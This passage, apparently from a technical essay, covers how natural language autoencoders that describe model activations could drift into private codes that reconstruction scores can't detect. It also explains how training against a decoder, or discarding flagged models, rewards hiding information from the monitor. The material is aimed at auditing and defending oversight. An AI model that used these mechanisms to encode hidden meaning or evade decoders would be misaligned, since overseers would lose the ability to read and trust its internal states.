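Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, have an objective much like CycleGAN's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that the English text replaces the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a penalty keeps the text readable, as CycleGAN's discriminators kept its maps looking like maps. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could therefore develop a private code in which ordinary-looking words encode something other than their usual meaning.

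Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let AV be the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor, and σ any reversible rule for replacing one text with another, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" throughout. If the verbaliser applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

(AR ∘ σ<sup>−1</sup>) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

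The reconstructed activations and every score based on them stay exactly the same, but a person who reads the descriptions now gets the wrong facts. Training therefore doesn't reward ordinary meanings over others, although starting from English examples strongly biases it toward the ordinary ones.

To test whether real systems drift, Denamganaï used the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on 96 and 93 conversations, respectively. Each test included a short, true account of a conversation and up to eight altered versions with one or two details changed. An automatic reader used a reconstructor to turn the autoencoder's description and each account into activations, then ranked the accounts by how closely their activations matched the description's. If a pair shared a private code, its own reconstructor should have ranked the accounts more accurately than the other pair's reconstructor.

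The score is the improvement over a description of an unrelated conversation, as a share of the possible improvement. For Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's reconstructor scored 17.8 percent and Gemma's scored 18.1 percent, so there was no sign of a private code. For Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's, which suggests some shared conventions. But when Denamganaï reworded the true account, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and the paper does not explain why.

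Private codes are not the main reason these descriptions are hard to use. A language model that read them as ordinary English scored only 12 percent for Qwen and 26 percent for Gemma, but almost 100 percent when given the conversation itself. Qwen's own reconstructor, which would have decoded any private code, did little better.

Denamganaï also had an outside model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. This typically moved the reconstruction only 2 percent of the way towards that of an unrelated description, while shuffling the original words moved it 15 percent. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention lies mostly in word order. But shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning, so it would also affect a reconstructor that relied only on ordinary English. About one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way, and nothing in the text showed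 which ones would.

### Judging which grade applies

Researchers can also deliberately train models to defeat decoders, so an auditor can't assume that an opaque representation belongs to the mildest grade. A decoder's failure doesn't reveal the grade, because all three can cause it. How the representation came about is a better guide, and an auditor can ask:

- Did any decoder's output influence the training, whether through the objective, the choice of training data or the choice of which model to keep?
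- Did training reward keeping some information while also rewarding an appearance that leaves it out, as with the maps?
- Would the system, or anyone who controls it, gain something if the decoder failed?

If the answer to all three is no, by-product opacity is the reasonable assumption. Ordinary image classifiers usually qualify.

If the history is unknown or suspicious, the auditor can train a fresh decoder on the frozen representation and compare it with any decoder that took part in training. A large gap, like the one Elazar and Goldberg found, suggests that training rewarded opacity. The auditor can also add very slight noise to the representation. If a component that receives it suddenly does much worse while the auditor's decoders read the same things as before, the component may depend on a signal that those decoders miss. Ordinary networks can be sensitive to small changes too, so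 this result is only a reason to look further.

It also helps to use decoders from a different model family, trained separately from the system under study, since they share none of its private conventions. More generally, Drexler calls diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks.

None of these experiments would reveal good encryption. An auditor who suspects encryption has to rely on controls such as Drexler's limits on what a system receives, because a system can't encrypt information it never received.

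### When a decoder's output becomes a training signal

A decoder that only reads a frozen representation can't change the representation's grade of opacity. For example, a natural language autoencoder's descriptions may drift into a private code, but the activations of the model under study don't change.

This changes if a developer trains the model to lower the decoder's score. Suppose a delivery-planning service stores customers' health conditions, and the developer adds a penalty to its training objective:

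task loss + λ × (decoder's score for health information).

The service can lower the penalty by dropping the information or by storing it in a form the decoder can't read. If the information helps with planning, dropping it raises the task loss, whereas storing it in a new form may barely affect the loss. Training then favours hiding the information, which turns by-product opacity into rewarded opacity. The penalty may still remove some information, as Elazar and Goldberg's adversary did, but the decoder's low score is no longer good evidence of how much was removed.

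Choosing among finished models has a similar effect, even if the decoder is never part of the training objective. Suppose every version of the service contains health information, and the decoder has an independent 90 percent chance of detecting it in each one. A developer who discards each version the decoder flags and trains another, up to ten in all, has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 percent, chance of ending up with one that passes. That version still contains health information, and the developer has selected it because the decoder missed it. A final check therefore needs a decoder that has not influenced the training or choice of model. If the developer trains again after a bad result, that decoder has also influenced the selection, and the next version needs a new one.
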